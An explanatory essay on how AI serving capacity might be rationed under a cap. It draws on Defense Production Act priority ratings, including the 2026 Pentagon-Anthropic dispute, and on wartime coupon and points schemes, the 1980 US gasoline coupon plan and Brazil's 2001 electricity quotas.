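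The part that matters for rationing is Title I, on priorities and allocations, whose usual tool is the rated order. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order from August, sets out the two grades still in use. DX is for programs "of the highest national priority", and DO is for every other authorized program. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. If two orders have the same grade, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first.

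The Commerce Department writes the general rules and delegates the power to rate orders to other departments. Before an official can rate a contract, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security, or a delegate, must find that the program behind it is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Defense Department decides which nuclear weapons programs qualify for DX. Contractors cannot assign themselves a rating, but they must pass the one they receive on to their subcontractors, who must pass it on to their suppliers, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). An AI company with a rated contract would put the same rating on its order for cloud capacity, and the cloud company could put it on an order for chips.

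Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a valid rated order includes the rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the rules. The supplier must then accept the order and fill it even if other customers have to wait. The rule, as reproduced on FEMA's page *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, also bars suppliers from charging more or imposing different terms than they would for a comparable unrated order. The government does not compensate the customers it displaces, and the Act shields the supplier from damages for delays caused by complying.

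Suppliers have some grounds for refusal. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage, but it may not reject an order because lower-rated or unrated work is in the way. It must also reject a DO order that would delay rated orders it has already accepted. It may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, and it may refuse to supply an item or service it does not provide. The Commerce Department can override these last two grounds, both of which became important in the argument over AI.

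Two grades are easier to keep apart than the wartime ladder, but the DO grade is already common. The Defense Department has estimated that it places around 300,000 rated orders a year. The DX grade remains effective because senior officials tightly control the list of programs that can use it. Still, the Department of Energy's order allows some upward drift, because when several programs pay for one component or service that cannot be split, the whole of it takes the highest rating that applies to any of them. A shared AI service used for both warhead maintenance and travel bookings could carry a DX rating for all its traffic unless the agency bought the service separately for each use.

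In normal times DO inflation does little harm, because rated orders are a small part of most markets and suppliers can expand. Under a serving cap, every hour used for a rated order would be taken from another user. With 100 million GPU-hours a month, as in the earlier example, 30 million hours of rated orders would leave 70 million for everyone else. The rating system has no built-in limit on defense's share.

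Title I's other power, allocation, can set such a limit. Under Commerce's rules, a set-aside makes a supplier hold capacity ready for rated orders, a directive tells a company to do or stop doing something, and an allotment fixes the most that anyone may use for a stated purpose. The allotment is a smaller version of the Controlled Materials Plan. Companies must obey allocation orders too, without charging more for the capacity, according to *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* in eCFR, the government's online rulebook. The Department of Energy calls any request for an allocation "extraordinary" and sends it to senior leaders.

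The law sets a higher bar for dividing up a whole market. The President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute requires these findings only for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so agencies can rate thousands of routine orders without a presidential finding each time. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents them more broadly, as conditions for any use of Title I. A government that wanted to divide all AI serving under the Defense Production Act would almost certainly need these findings.

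"National defense" covers more than the armed forces. The Department of Energy's definition includes energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act for medical supplies during the pandemic. A hospital system under cyberattack would have a plausible claim to a rating for AI services, but a university's history department would not, nor would most ordinary businesses or schools. The Act therefore gives priority to one broad class of AI uses and lets providers decide how to allocate the rest.

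That class also keeps growing. In March 2026 an executive order gave the Department of Energy direct power over contracts for energy needs under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In April President Trump made five determinations under Title III, which funds expanded production. They covered the power grid, natural gas, coal, petroleum and large energy projects generally. The Federation asks which of them will come first, given limited staff and funds. The determinations concern subsidies rather than places in a queue, but officials who call everything a priority still face the same problem as in 1942.

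### Would a rating reach an AI service?

The case for applying priority orders to chips is fairly straightforward. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that the President could declare AI chips scarce and essential, buy them ahead of private customers and use them to build a public cloud, a reserve of computing power under public control. Dodge concedes that the purchases could displace important private uses in the short run, and cites a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which experts warned that the displaced customer might be a maker of lifesaving medical equipment.

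Services raise harder questions, as the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. Officials warned that if he did not, they might invoke the Act to use the software anyway or declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted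 Use of AI by Military* (2026).

The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates three demands the government might make. The mildest is for an agency to get the same Claude as everyone else, but ahead of other customers. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, since agencies already use it for software and computer services. Nobody contested it in the dispute. Providers with software like Cunningham's token pools could comply easily, since they would only have to move the agency's account into a class with guaranteed capacity.

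The second demand, probably the one the Pentagon had in mind, was for Claude without the contract's restrictions. The main issue is whether that is the same product Anthropic already sells. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the model. But the priority rules let a supplier reject a buyer who refuses its regular terms, so the government would need the Commerce Department to override that ground for refusal, or it would have to use the allocation power instead. That power is very broad, since the statute lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the rules let it refuse to supply what it does not offer.

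It is unclear whether the statute lets the government force a company to supply something new. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think it does. Baker himself thinks Congress would have needed to say so plainly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which judges distrust sweeping powers drawn from vague wording, supports his reading. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act and AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the government is slightly more likely to win because the allocation language is so broad.

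That edge seems fair for contract terms, but it shrinks once the government asks for changes to the model. Its third possible demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, looks much more like ordering a new product. The government has some support in the Act's text, which defines services to include developing a critical technology item. But when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. That precedent helps Anthropic only partly, because the FBI relied on a weaker, gap-filling procedural statute. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's training choices count as speech, which courts have not decided.

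The government did not test any of these arguments that week. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is hard to call a product a security risk while also calling it so essential that its maker must supply it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

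Neither ruling was about the Defense Production Act, but one passage in the Washington opinion could matter for it. The majority noted that Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude itself. If so, an order for an unrestricted Claude arguably requires a different model, which would strengthen Anthropic's claim that the government is asking for something the company does not sell.

The uncontested power matters most for rationing. The government can already claim a place at the front of the queue, and a serving cap would make that place far more valuable. The government may not even need a formal order, because companies face criminal penalties for disobeying one, and Baker notes that having the power available can be enough to get results in negotiation. If a provider quietly favors an agency to avoid an order, there is no rated order for the public to count. Formal orders do leave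 records, and the nuclear weapons arm of the Department of Energy has to report the number and dollar value of its DO and DX orders each year.

### An Act with an expiry date

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, with lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The annual defense law of December 2025 moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

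The next extension was shorter. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on September 2 that runs to December 11, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the powers the law extends. The Act therefore remained in force as of December 5. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on November 30 that another stopgap looked inevitable. The White House had suggested one lasting until March 31, but it was not yet certain whether the next stopgap would again include the Act.

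If the Defense Production Act lapsed, existing rated contracts would continue, but agencies could not issue new ones or add ratings to existing unrated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under open-ended contracts they had already signed. Customers buy AI services as a continuous flow, so a lapse would favor an agency that had signed a large rated contract early, while a hospital network that first needed a rating during the lapse could not get one.

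Congress is also considering a longer extension of the Act, to September 2031, in H.R. 7688. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. It would allow Title I priorities only during a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. A shortage caused by a serving cap would therefore not be enough to justify rated orders, but the President could still declare a national emergency and has already declared one over energy supply.

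## Coupons and points for consumers in wartime

Officials could use priority ratings and metal allotments to decide between the claims of factories and government agencies, but they could not rank millions of family dinners and car trips. The British and American governments therefore used coupons to ration household purchases during the Second World War. A buyer had to hand over coupons as well as money, so a rich customer could buy no more of a rationed good than a poor customer with the same coupons.

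### Equal amounts of bacon and sugar

Before the war, Britain imported more than half its meat and about 70% of its cheese and sugar, and German submarines could sink the ships that carried them. On January 8, 1940, the Ministry of Food began to ration bacon, butter and sugar, and later added meat, tea, cheese and other foods. People registered with particular shops, and the Ministry supplied each shop with enough for its registered customers. Rations changed with supply, and the sugar ration, for example, varied between 8 and 16 ounces a week.

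A fixed ration is easy to explain and check, but it assumes that people need roughly the same amount. A coal miner needs far more food than a clerk, so the Ministry did not ration potatoes or, until after the war, bread. Anyone still hungry could fill up on these. The Ministry also gave underground miners and farm workers 8 ounces of cheese a week when most people got 3, and gave supplements to the sick and people in unhealthy jobs, according to the University of Oxford's *Rationing in Britain during World War II*. World History Encyclopedia's *Rationing in Wartime Britain* adds that from July 1940 young children and nursing mothers on low incomes could have a free pint of milk a day.

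Use of AI varies much more from person to person than appetite does. If everyone in the world had an equal share of the tokens served in 2026, about 54,000 each a day, an employee using them at Meta's reported rate would run out within two minutes of starting an eight-hour day. Many other people would have tokens left over. Small models running on people's own machines could serve as an unrationed supplement, as bread and potatoes did in wartime Britain, provided the cap did not count them.

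### Points that people could spend as they liked

By the end of 1940 tinned salmon, meat and fruit had almost disappeared from British shops, although none was rationed, according to Norman Longmate's *The Kitchen Front*. There was too little of any one kind to promise everybody a regular amount, and a monthly tin of salmon would have been wasted on people who disliked it. From December 1, 1941, the Ministry therefore gave every holder of a ration book 16 points a month, later 20, to spend on any food in the scheme. The scheme began with canned meat, fish and beans and later covered more foods, according to a wartime guide reproduced in The 1940s Experiment's *Rationing in the UK* (2022). Shoppers did not have to register and could spend their points wherever they found the goods.

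Each food had a price in points as well as in money, which let officials control the total while shoppers chose what to buy. Suppose a million people have 20 points each, and the shops expect 800,000 tins of salmon and 4 million tins of beans. If salmon costs 10 points and beans cost 3, the whole stock costs 8 million + 12 million = 20 million points, which is what people hold. If the salmon then sells out while beans pile up, the Ministry can raise salmon to 15 points and cut beans to 2. The stock still costs 20 million points (12 million + 8 million), but someone who likes beans can now have ten tins instead of six, and salmon buyers have to give up more of everything else.

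The British government also used points for clothing from June 1941, but set them by the material and labor in each garment. A woman's skirt took seven coupons from a yearly allowance of 66, which fell to 24 by the end of the war.

An AI allowance could work like the clothing scheme. Suppose each person gets 1,000 points a month, a quick question takes 1 point and a long agent task takes 100. Each person could use their points for ten long tasks, a thousand quick questions or a mixture. As long as the point values match the chip time each request takes, the maximum computing power a person can use is the same whichever they choose. Officials would not need to guess how many people want each kind of request, because the same chips can serve both. They would need to set point values by scarcity, as with salmon, only for busy hours or for a model that runs on a few special machines.

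The subscription allowances of 2026 already let customers choose how to spend them, as wartime points did, but the companies set the point prices and could change them at will. The length of the allowance period would matter more for a public AI allowance than it did for food, because unused chip time, unlike tinned food, cannot be stored.

### Extra gasoline for some drivers

Gasoline needs depend heavily on a person's job and where they live, so the American government gave drivers a small basic ration and let some apply for more. Rationing began in May 1942 in 17 eastern states, which had relied on tankers for 95% of their petroleum products until the government took the ships off the route. The government extended rationing nationwide in December, mainly to save rubber. American Heritage's *How Americans Met the First Great Gasoline Crisis* points out that much of the country had no gasoline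 shortage in 1942, but people who bought less gasoline drove less and wore out fewer tires.

A windshield sticker showed each driver's gasoline ration class. According to Ghosts of DC's *Gas Rationing in Washington, D.C* (2026), most people got an A sticker, which allowed 2 to 4 gallons a week for nonessential driving. A B sticker allowed 8 to 10 gallons for long commutes with at least three passengers. Doctors and mail carriers could get a C sticker, which allowed the larger amounts their work required, and an X sticker had no limit. The station attendant checked the sticker against the license plate and tore out the coupons. A coupon did not guarantee gasoline, and one Washington station had put up a sold-out sign by 8:30 on a June morning. British grocers largely avoided this problem because their deliveries matched their customer registrations.

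Supplements give people a reason to exaggerate their needs. Under the first emergency scheme, fewer than a quarter of drivers in the 17 states took the basic A card, according to Time's *First Blow*. Owners listed station wagons as ambulances, and one man requested extra gasoline for an "allergy to trolley cars". The Office of Price Administration, which ran the scheme, ordered local boards to publish the names of people with B and X cards and reminded them that a false claim could lead to ten years in prison. People in one New York county then handed back 500 X cards. Publicity was an easy way to discourage false claims, and a government could use it on institutions that claim extra AI capacity, though publishing a list of individual patients would be unacceptable.

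Members of Congress were less willing to give up their cards. The majority leader, Alben Barkley, told the Senate on May 14 that members were about 200 of the 6,000 people who received X cards on the first day of registration in Washington (Congressional Record, 1942). Senator Sheridan Downey of California had proposed that senators waive any special privileges under gasoline rationing. He argued that need was the only fair basis for a ration, that the public would not obey rules its leaders escaped, and that officials in every state and village would soon claim unlimited gasoline too.

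Barkley replied that cardholders had already signed a pledge to use the gasoline only for official business. He drove to government departments on behalf of constituents, used 14 to 25 gallons a week, and would save nothing by taking a taxi. Robert La Follette of Wisconsin said the resolution would amount to the Senate declaring that its members' word was no good. The Senate defeated it 62–2.

Barkley made a reasonable case for a larger ration, but a card for 25 gallons a week would have been enough. Nobody adds up what the members of an unlimited class may take, which was also the weakness of the A-1 rating for steel. The unlimited class also annoyed people on the basic ration. Time printed a letter from a woman in New Jersey who told Senator Warren Barbour that his refusal to give up his privileges was a "humiliating disappointment", although the Congressional Record lists Barbour as absent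 through illness that day. A serving cap that exempted officials' own use of AI would probably cause similar resentment.

### Diets, driving and public support

The British poor had the most to gain from equal rations. In *Food, Health and Income* (1936), the nutritionist John Boyd Orr estimated that the poorest group drank 1.8 pints of milk per person per week and the richest 5.5. The historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska finds that these class differences in diet narrowed during the war but did not disappear. Infant deaths in England and Wales rose from 51 per thousand births in 1939 to 60 in 1941, then fell to 46 by 1945.

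Coupons were only part of the reason. A coupon is useless to a family that cannot afford the food, so the government controlled prices and spent £145 million on food subsidies in 1942–43. Full employment raised incomes, and the milk schemes helped mothers and children directly. Similarly, a free AI allowance would do little for a clinic that could not pay for the service or for staff who knew how to use it.

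The end of sugar rationing in September 1953 gives clearer evidence that the coupons themselves limited consumption. The economists Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler (2024) report that adults' average sugar intake then roughly doubled, from about 41 to 80 grams a day. American rationing also had a large effect. Highway gasoline use fell by about a third between 1941 and 1944, though the shortage of tires and cars must account for some of that.

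The rich could still get around British rationing by eating in restaurants, where meals required no coupons, and people resented those who could afford to do so regularly. In May 1942 the Ministry limited restaurant meals to three courses and five shillings, but let luxury hotels add extra charges.

Public support was nevertheless very high. In early 1942 government interviewers asked 4,577 people across England what they thought of food rationing, and all of them approved in principle, according to MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*. A unanimous answer to government interviewers in wartime is hard to take at face value. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *What was rationing, when did it start and when did it end?* describes the survey's findings that year as strong support with signs of strain. People also expected rationing to end with the war, whereas a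 serving cap might be permanent.

### Black markets and the ban on selling coupons

Illegal trade grew up around every scheme. The University of Oxford describes a thriving black market in British food, but officials could count only prosecutions, so estimates of its size are largely guesswork. In 1944 the Office of Price Administration estimated that the black market in American gasoline was about 2.5 million gallons a day, or around 5% of sales.

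Much of that gasoline moved on forged or stolen coupons. A station had to pass coupons to its supplier to restock, so it could not keep selling gasoline without them, but it could pass on convincing forgeries. Forgers favored the C coupons, which were worth the most. The government made drivers write their license numbers on coupons, and Pittsburgh opened a night court for gasoline cases in May 1943. AI allowances would be account entries, which are harder to forge than coupons, but people could share a password much more easily than a ration book.

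Selling a genuine coupon was generally illegal too. Governments banned it partly because they were asking everyone to make the same sacrifice and did not want the rich to buy their way out. The ban also helped ensure that each ration served its purpose. A parent who sold the family's butter coupons might leave the children without butter, and a doctor who sold C coupons plainly had not needed them. The ban also made enforcement easier, because a loose coupon was suspicious. American shopkeepers were supposed to refuse any stamp they had not torn from the book themselves, though a customer could claim that it had fallen out.

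Another reason to ban coupon sales is that a ban allows a larger basic ration, because some people never use all their coupons. If 10% of coupons normally go unused, officials can issue coupons for 100 gallons when they have only 90. If people can sell their spare coupons, nearly all of them will be used, and officials have to cut everyone's ration by a tenth to stay within the supply. But under a ban, people with spare coupons get no reward for using less.

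### The American plan for coupons that people could sell

After the oil crises of the 1970s, American officials designed a gasoline rationing scheme that would let people legally sell their coupons. The Nixon administration had prepared an early version, which Time called "a kind of Government-sanctioned black market" and planners called a "white market". The House rejected President Carter's first plan in 1979 by 246 votes to 159. In *Public Law 96-102* (1979), Congress then made it easier to adopt a new plan and asked that everyone share the burden of a shortage. Carter's revised plan became a standby measure in July 1980. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980) allowed the President to impose rationing only in a severe shortage, normally one of at least 20% lasting 30 days or more.

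Under the U.S. standby plan for rationing motor fuel, owners would have received a ration check for each registered vehicle and exchanged it for coupons. Firms would have received a percentage of their past use, with more for priority activities such as emergency services, farming, defense and newspaper delivery. States would have held at least 5% in reserve for hardship cases. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (1980) estimates the effect on households. A 20% shortage would have reduced the yearly supply from 112.4 billion gallons to 89.9 billion. State and national reserves would have taken 5.4 billion, and firms and public bodies 30.2 billion, since most would have kept 80% of their usual amount and priority users 90%. Each private car would have had about 42 gallons a month. This was 30% less than usual, a larger cut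 than the national shortage, because so much of the supply was already committed to the reserves, firms and public bodies.

The department also estimated what a coupon would sell for. It assumed that gasoline cost $1.20 a gallon before the shortage and $1.23 under rationing, and that demand had an elasticity of −0.25, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about a quarter of 1%. Without rationing, the price that would cut demand to 80% of its old level was:

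$1.20 × 0.8^(1/−0.25) = $1.20 × 0.8^(−4) = $2.93

A coupon for one gallon would therefore be worth $2.93 − $1.23 = $1.70. With an elasticity of −0.15, which the department thought less likely, it would be worth $4.09. The gap between the two figures shows how hard it was to predict a coupon's price.

If the price of gasoline had simply risen to that level, suppliers would have gained about $160 billion a year in scarcity rent. Coupons would have given most of it to the people and firms who received them. Members of Congress and the public objected that rich families would buy all the gasoline they wanted while the poor went without. The department replied that nobody would have to sell, that sellers would earn money by driving less, and that the alternative for people who needed more was a long appeal to a ration board. It estimated the effect on the average household at each income level,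 assuming a coupon price of $1.70:

| Yearly household income after tax (1977 dollars) | Average yearly gain or cost from coupons (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Less than $5,000 | Gains $163 |
| $5,000 to $9,999 | Gains $97 |
| $10,000 to $14,999 | Pays $39 |
| $15,000 to $19,999 | Pays $65 |
| $20,000 to $24,999 | Pays $154 |
| $25,000 to $29,999 | Pays $158 |
| At least $30,000 | Pays $97 |

Poorer households would have gained on average because they used less gasoline per car. This is good evidence against the claim that legal coupon sales must hurt the poor, but results would have varied widely between households. A worker who drove 15,000 miles a year in a car that got 10 miles to the gallon would have had to spend $1,693 on extra coupons, and a family without a car would have received no coupons to sell. Giving coupons to licensed drivers instead would have helped low-income households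 more, but the department preferred to allocate them by vehicle because vehicle ownership tracked driving more closely and because rural and suburban families would have lost under a driver-based plan.

Even this plan required states to stop recipients from selling the extra coupons they got for hardship, which went to people such as disabled commuters who could not afford to buy more. The rule would have been easy to get around, since a recipient could use the hardship coupons and sell the ordinary ones. An AI scheme that gave a clinic both a saleable basic quota and an unsaleable medical supplement would have the same problem.

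Fraud and mistakes would also have mattered more because coupons could be sold legally. One quarter's coupons would have been worth about $40 billion, and the department expected that in the first quarter as many as 10 million motorists might get coupons they were not entitled to and 15 million might not receive theirs. An internal memo, the CFO Gasoline Rationing Task Force's *Gasoline Rationing Presentation Feasibility, Cost, and Schedule* (1980), called the coupons a new form of money and the plan in effect a program for distributing income. GAO, Congress's auditor, noted that the department had to trade fairness against workability in its emergency measures and leaned toward workability.

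The government never put the plan into effect. In January 1981 President Reagan ended federal price controls on oil, and without a controlled price a coupon would not have been worth buying.

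## Brazil's electricity quotas of 2001 and 2002

Two decades after the United States planned its saleable gasoline coupons, Brazil used a similar scheme for electricity. From June 2001 to February 2002, the government gave customers in most of the country a monthly quota, usually 80% of what they had used a year earlier, and let large users trade theirs. The fullest account is *Implementing Power Rationing in a Sensible Way* (2005), which Luiz Maurer, Mario Pereira and José Rosenblatt wrote for ESMAP, an energy program of the World Bank and the United Nations. Pereira and Rosenblatt had advised the Brazilian government during the crisis, which is a reason to treat their praise for the scheme with some caution.

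### Why Brazil rejected blackouts

Brazil's main grid got 88% of its electricity from dams. Reservoir levels had been falling since 1997 because the country built too few power plants. The Northeast then had its worst drought on record, and the Southeast had its fourth worst in 70 years. When rationing began, the reservoirs were about 30% full. A normal dry season uses up 30–40% of their capacity, so at the usual rate of use they could have run dry before the rains returned.

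Most electricity distributors wanted rolling blackouts, cutting off one district after another. They argued that customers wouldn't respond to prices, and that more than a fifth would contest their quotas. But Brazil was short of water, not of generators. A household that lost power in the afternoon could do its laundry in the evening, and generating the electricity would use just as much water from the reservoirs. One distributor calculated that it would have to cut customers off for more than 16 hours a day to save enough electricity.

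Blackouts would also have fallen unevenly. In the city of São Paulo, 1,250 of the 1,700 local power lines served at least one hospital, police station or other essential customer. If the company had spared those lines, everyone on the other 450 would have lost power for more than nine hours a day, while a shopping center that shared a line with a hospital would have lost none.

President Fernando Henrique Cardoso put his chief of staff, Pedro Parente, in charge, and people called Parente the "Minister of Rationing". The government announced on May 18, two weeks before the quotas took effect, that it would use them.

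### The rules for each class of customer

Officials set each quota as a share of the customer's average use over three months of 2000 (May to July for households).

| Customer | Quota, as share of past use | Penalty for exceeding it | Reward for using less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households using up to 100 kWh a month | 100% | None if use stayed below 100 kWh | Twice the tariff for each kWh saved |
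| Other households | 80% | Surcharge and possible disconnection | Bonus, if funds allowed |
| Small businesses | 80% | Wholesale price for the excess, and a day's disconnection for each 3% over | Bonus, if funds allowed |
| Larger businesses, below 2.5 MW | 70–85%, by activity | Same as for small businesses | Could sell unused quota |
| Largest businesses, above 2.5 MW | 70–85%, by activity | Wholesale price for the excess | Could sell unused quota, including at auction |
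| Rural customers | 90% | A day's disconnection for each 6% over | None |
| Mostly government buildings | 65% | Warning, then disconnection | None |

Hospitals, schools and prisons had their own rules. A household that exceeded its quota got a warning the first time, lost power for three days the second time, and lost it for four to six days each time after that. The distributors admitted that they could not disconnect every offender, so they chose some at random or by district.

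Households could not trade quotas, mainly because the distributors could not have handled so many small transactions. The bonus gave households some of the incentive to save that trading would have provided, since anyone who saved more than the rules required was in effect selling the difference back.

### A household's bill and a factory's choice

Take a household that used 400 kWh a month in 2000. At the full tariff of about R$0.22 per kWh (R$2.40 was worth about one US dollar), it paid R$88. Its quota was 320 kWh, and if it kept to that, its bill fell to R$70.40. If it went on using 400 kWh, it paid a 50% surcharge on everything between 200 and 500 kWh:

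(200 × R$0.22) + (200 × R$0.33) = R$110

The last 80 kWh therefore cost R$39.60, more than twice the usual price. ESMAP elsewhere describes the penalty more simply, as three times the tariff on everything above the quota, which would make the bill R$123.20. A rich household could easily have paid either amount, so the threat of disconnection mattered more to it than the surcharge.

A small household that cut its use from 90 kWh to 70 would owe R$15.40 at the full tariff, minus a bonus of R$8.80 for the 20 kWh it saved. It would pay R$6.60, a third of its old bill. Many such households paid a subsidized tariff, which would reduce all these amounts.

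Suppose a factory used 10,000 MWh a month, had a quota of 8,000, and earned R$200 per MWh after paying for materials, wages and electricity at the normal tariff. To keep up full output, it had to buy another 2,000 MWh of quota. In June 2001, quota sold for an average of R$580 per MWh at the official auctions, so the factory would have spent R$1.16 million to earn R$400,000 and was better off cutting output. In October, quota cost R$132 per MWh, so the factory could buy the 2,000 MWh for about R$265,000 and come out about R$135,000 ahead.

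Some factories did best by selling their quota. ESMAP estimates that an aluminum smelter would shut down rather than pay more than US$50 per MWh, or about R$120. Even in November, when the average monthly quota price was at its lowest, each MWh a smelter used cost it about R$188, including a tariff of about R$87 and the R$101 it could have earned by selling the quota. A computer center might have been willing to pay more than US$5,000 per MWh, so both sides could gain from a sale.

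### Savings, prices and output

Between June and December 2001, Brazilians in the rationed regions used about 20% less electricity than a year earlier. Households did best, saving between 24% and 28% in most months against an overall target of about 18%, which reflected an exemption for the smallest users. Shops and offices saved about 25% at their best, but only 13% by the end of the year, possibly because they wanted air conditioning as summer approached. ESMAP says industry also beat its quotas, but ESMAP's own monthly figures show that industry saved mostly 15–18% against a target of 20%.

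Savings also fell in the Northeast, from 24% in early July to 10% in early October, while the drought there continued. The government then declared extra public holidays so that businesses would close. It had prepared rolling blackouts as a fallback but never used them.

The government had expected poor households to save little, because they owned few appliances and could not afford efficient bulbs. But they saved so much that bonuses came to R$833 million, while surcharges raised only R$432 million, and the Treasury covered the difference. ESMAP takes their savings as proof that people respond to prices, because the smallest users faced no threat of disconnection. That is good evidence, but prices were not the only influence. People in the South, which had no quotas, also cut their use after media appeals, partly because they feared harsher measures later. The distributors never published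 how many customers they fined or disconnected, so nobody can separate the effects of the bonus, the threat and the appeals.

Trading probably contributed less than its reputation suggests. The official auctions handled 51,470 MWh, about 0.02% of consumption in the rationed area. Other markets with published figures, including the São Paulo stock exchange and a distributor's website, bring the total to roughly 300,000 MWh, well under 1%. Companies also traded unknown volumes privately. The fall in the auction price from R$580 to about R$100 suggests that businesses found cheaper ways to save electricity than they had expected. However, the market excluded households and small shops, some of which would have paid far more.

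The effect of rationing on the economy is hard to measure, because Argentina's financial collapse and the September 11 attacks came in the same months. Before rationing began, the Finance Ministry forecast that fixed quotas would reduce growth in 2001 from 4.4% to 2.4%, but that ideal trading of quotas would limit the loss to 0.8 percentage points. Early estimates put the actual loss at 1–2.5% of national income. Growth slowed to 0.5% in the third quarter. Unemployment stayed fairly stable, although one politician had predicted 856,000 lost jobs. ESMAP thinks that blackouts would have cost about another 1% of national income. That is plausible, because blackouts cut off important and unimportant uses of electricity alike, but it rests on rough estimates.

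Customers paid for part of the program later. Distributors and generators lost so much revenue that the government let them raise tariffs by 2.9% for households and 7.9% for other users for an average of six years.

The savings lasted much longer than the quotas. *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies* (Costa and Gerard, 2021) estimates that the program cut residential electricity use by 23%, and that half of that reduction persisted for at least 12 years. In a survey after rationing, 91% of customers said they had changed their habits, and 58% said they looked at the energy labels on appliances, up from 8%. AI users who learned to choose smaller models under a cap might keep doing so after it ended, though they would also keep finding new uses for AI.

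### Did the quotas reward heavy users?

The main objection to quotas based on past use is that they give most to those who used most before. Free permits for existing emitters attract the same complaint. In Brazil, a household that had used 1,000 kWh a month could still buy 800 kWh at the normal price, while one that had used 200 kWh could buy only 160. During the shortage, the wholesale price was about US$300 per MWh, but customers paid about US$40 per MWh within their quotas. This difference of about US$260 per MWh was an implicit subsidy, worth about US$208 a month to the first household and US$42 to the second. Households that had already bought efficient bulbs also had less left to cut.

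Brazil dealt with this objection fairly well for small users. They didn't have to cut their use and earned the most generous bonuses if they did, and exempting them lowered the overall savings target for households by only about two percentage points. Exempting light users of AI would probably reduce total savings just as little, since free access accounted for at most about 7% of Anthropic's computing costs in early 2026.

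Households whose circumstances had changed could appeal their quotas. Eletropaulo, which had 4.7 million customers in and around São Paulo, received 667,481 claims by late October and accepted 84% of them. People had moved, taken in relatives or been on vacation during the months used to set their quotas. Distributors had feared that appeals would overwhelm them, but this did not happen. Still, the number of successful claims shows that a household's past electricity use was often a poor guide to what it needed a year later, even though household use changes slowly.

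New businesses fared worst. In May 2001 the government banned new connections, except for homes, rural customers and anyone who already had a contract. An old factory could therefore keep most of its power and sell what it didn't need, while a new and more efficient competitor might get none. Trading did not fix this, because a company without a connection could not use quota it bought. ESMAP admits that newcomers would be a problem for any permanent version of the scheme, and expects that companies would lobby constantly for larger quotas.

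### Past use as a baseline for AI

All these problems would be much worse for AI serving. Brazilian electricity demand had been growing by 4–5% a year, so a year-old record was only slightly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that token volume grows tenfold a year, so a quota of 80% of last year's use would cover only 8% of what the average customer wants now.

Scaling everyone's quota up to fill the cap would not correct the shares. Suppose two hospitals each want 300 GPU-hours a month and the cap leaves 480 for the two of them. A year ago the first used 100 hours and the second, which was just starting, used 5. If they divide the 480 hours in proportion to past use, the first gets 457 and the second 23. The first then has 157 hours more than it wants. It can sell them to the second, which would put them to use, but the second would be paying the first for having started earlier.

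A more recent baseline would be easier to manipulate. Some Brazilian factories raised production when they heard that rationing was coming, but this did not increase their quotas, because officials used records from the year before. If AI quotas depended on last month's use, a company could raise its quota by having its agents run pointless tasks. Once a cap had been in force for a while, past use would also mostly reflect past quotas, so companies that started with large quotas would keep getting them even if nobody manipulated their usage.

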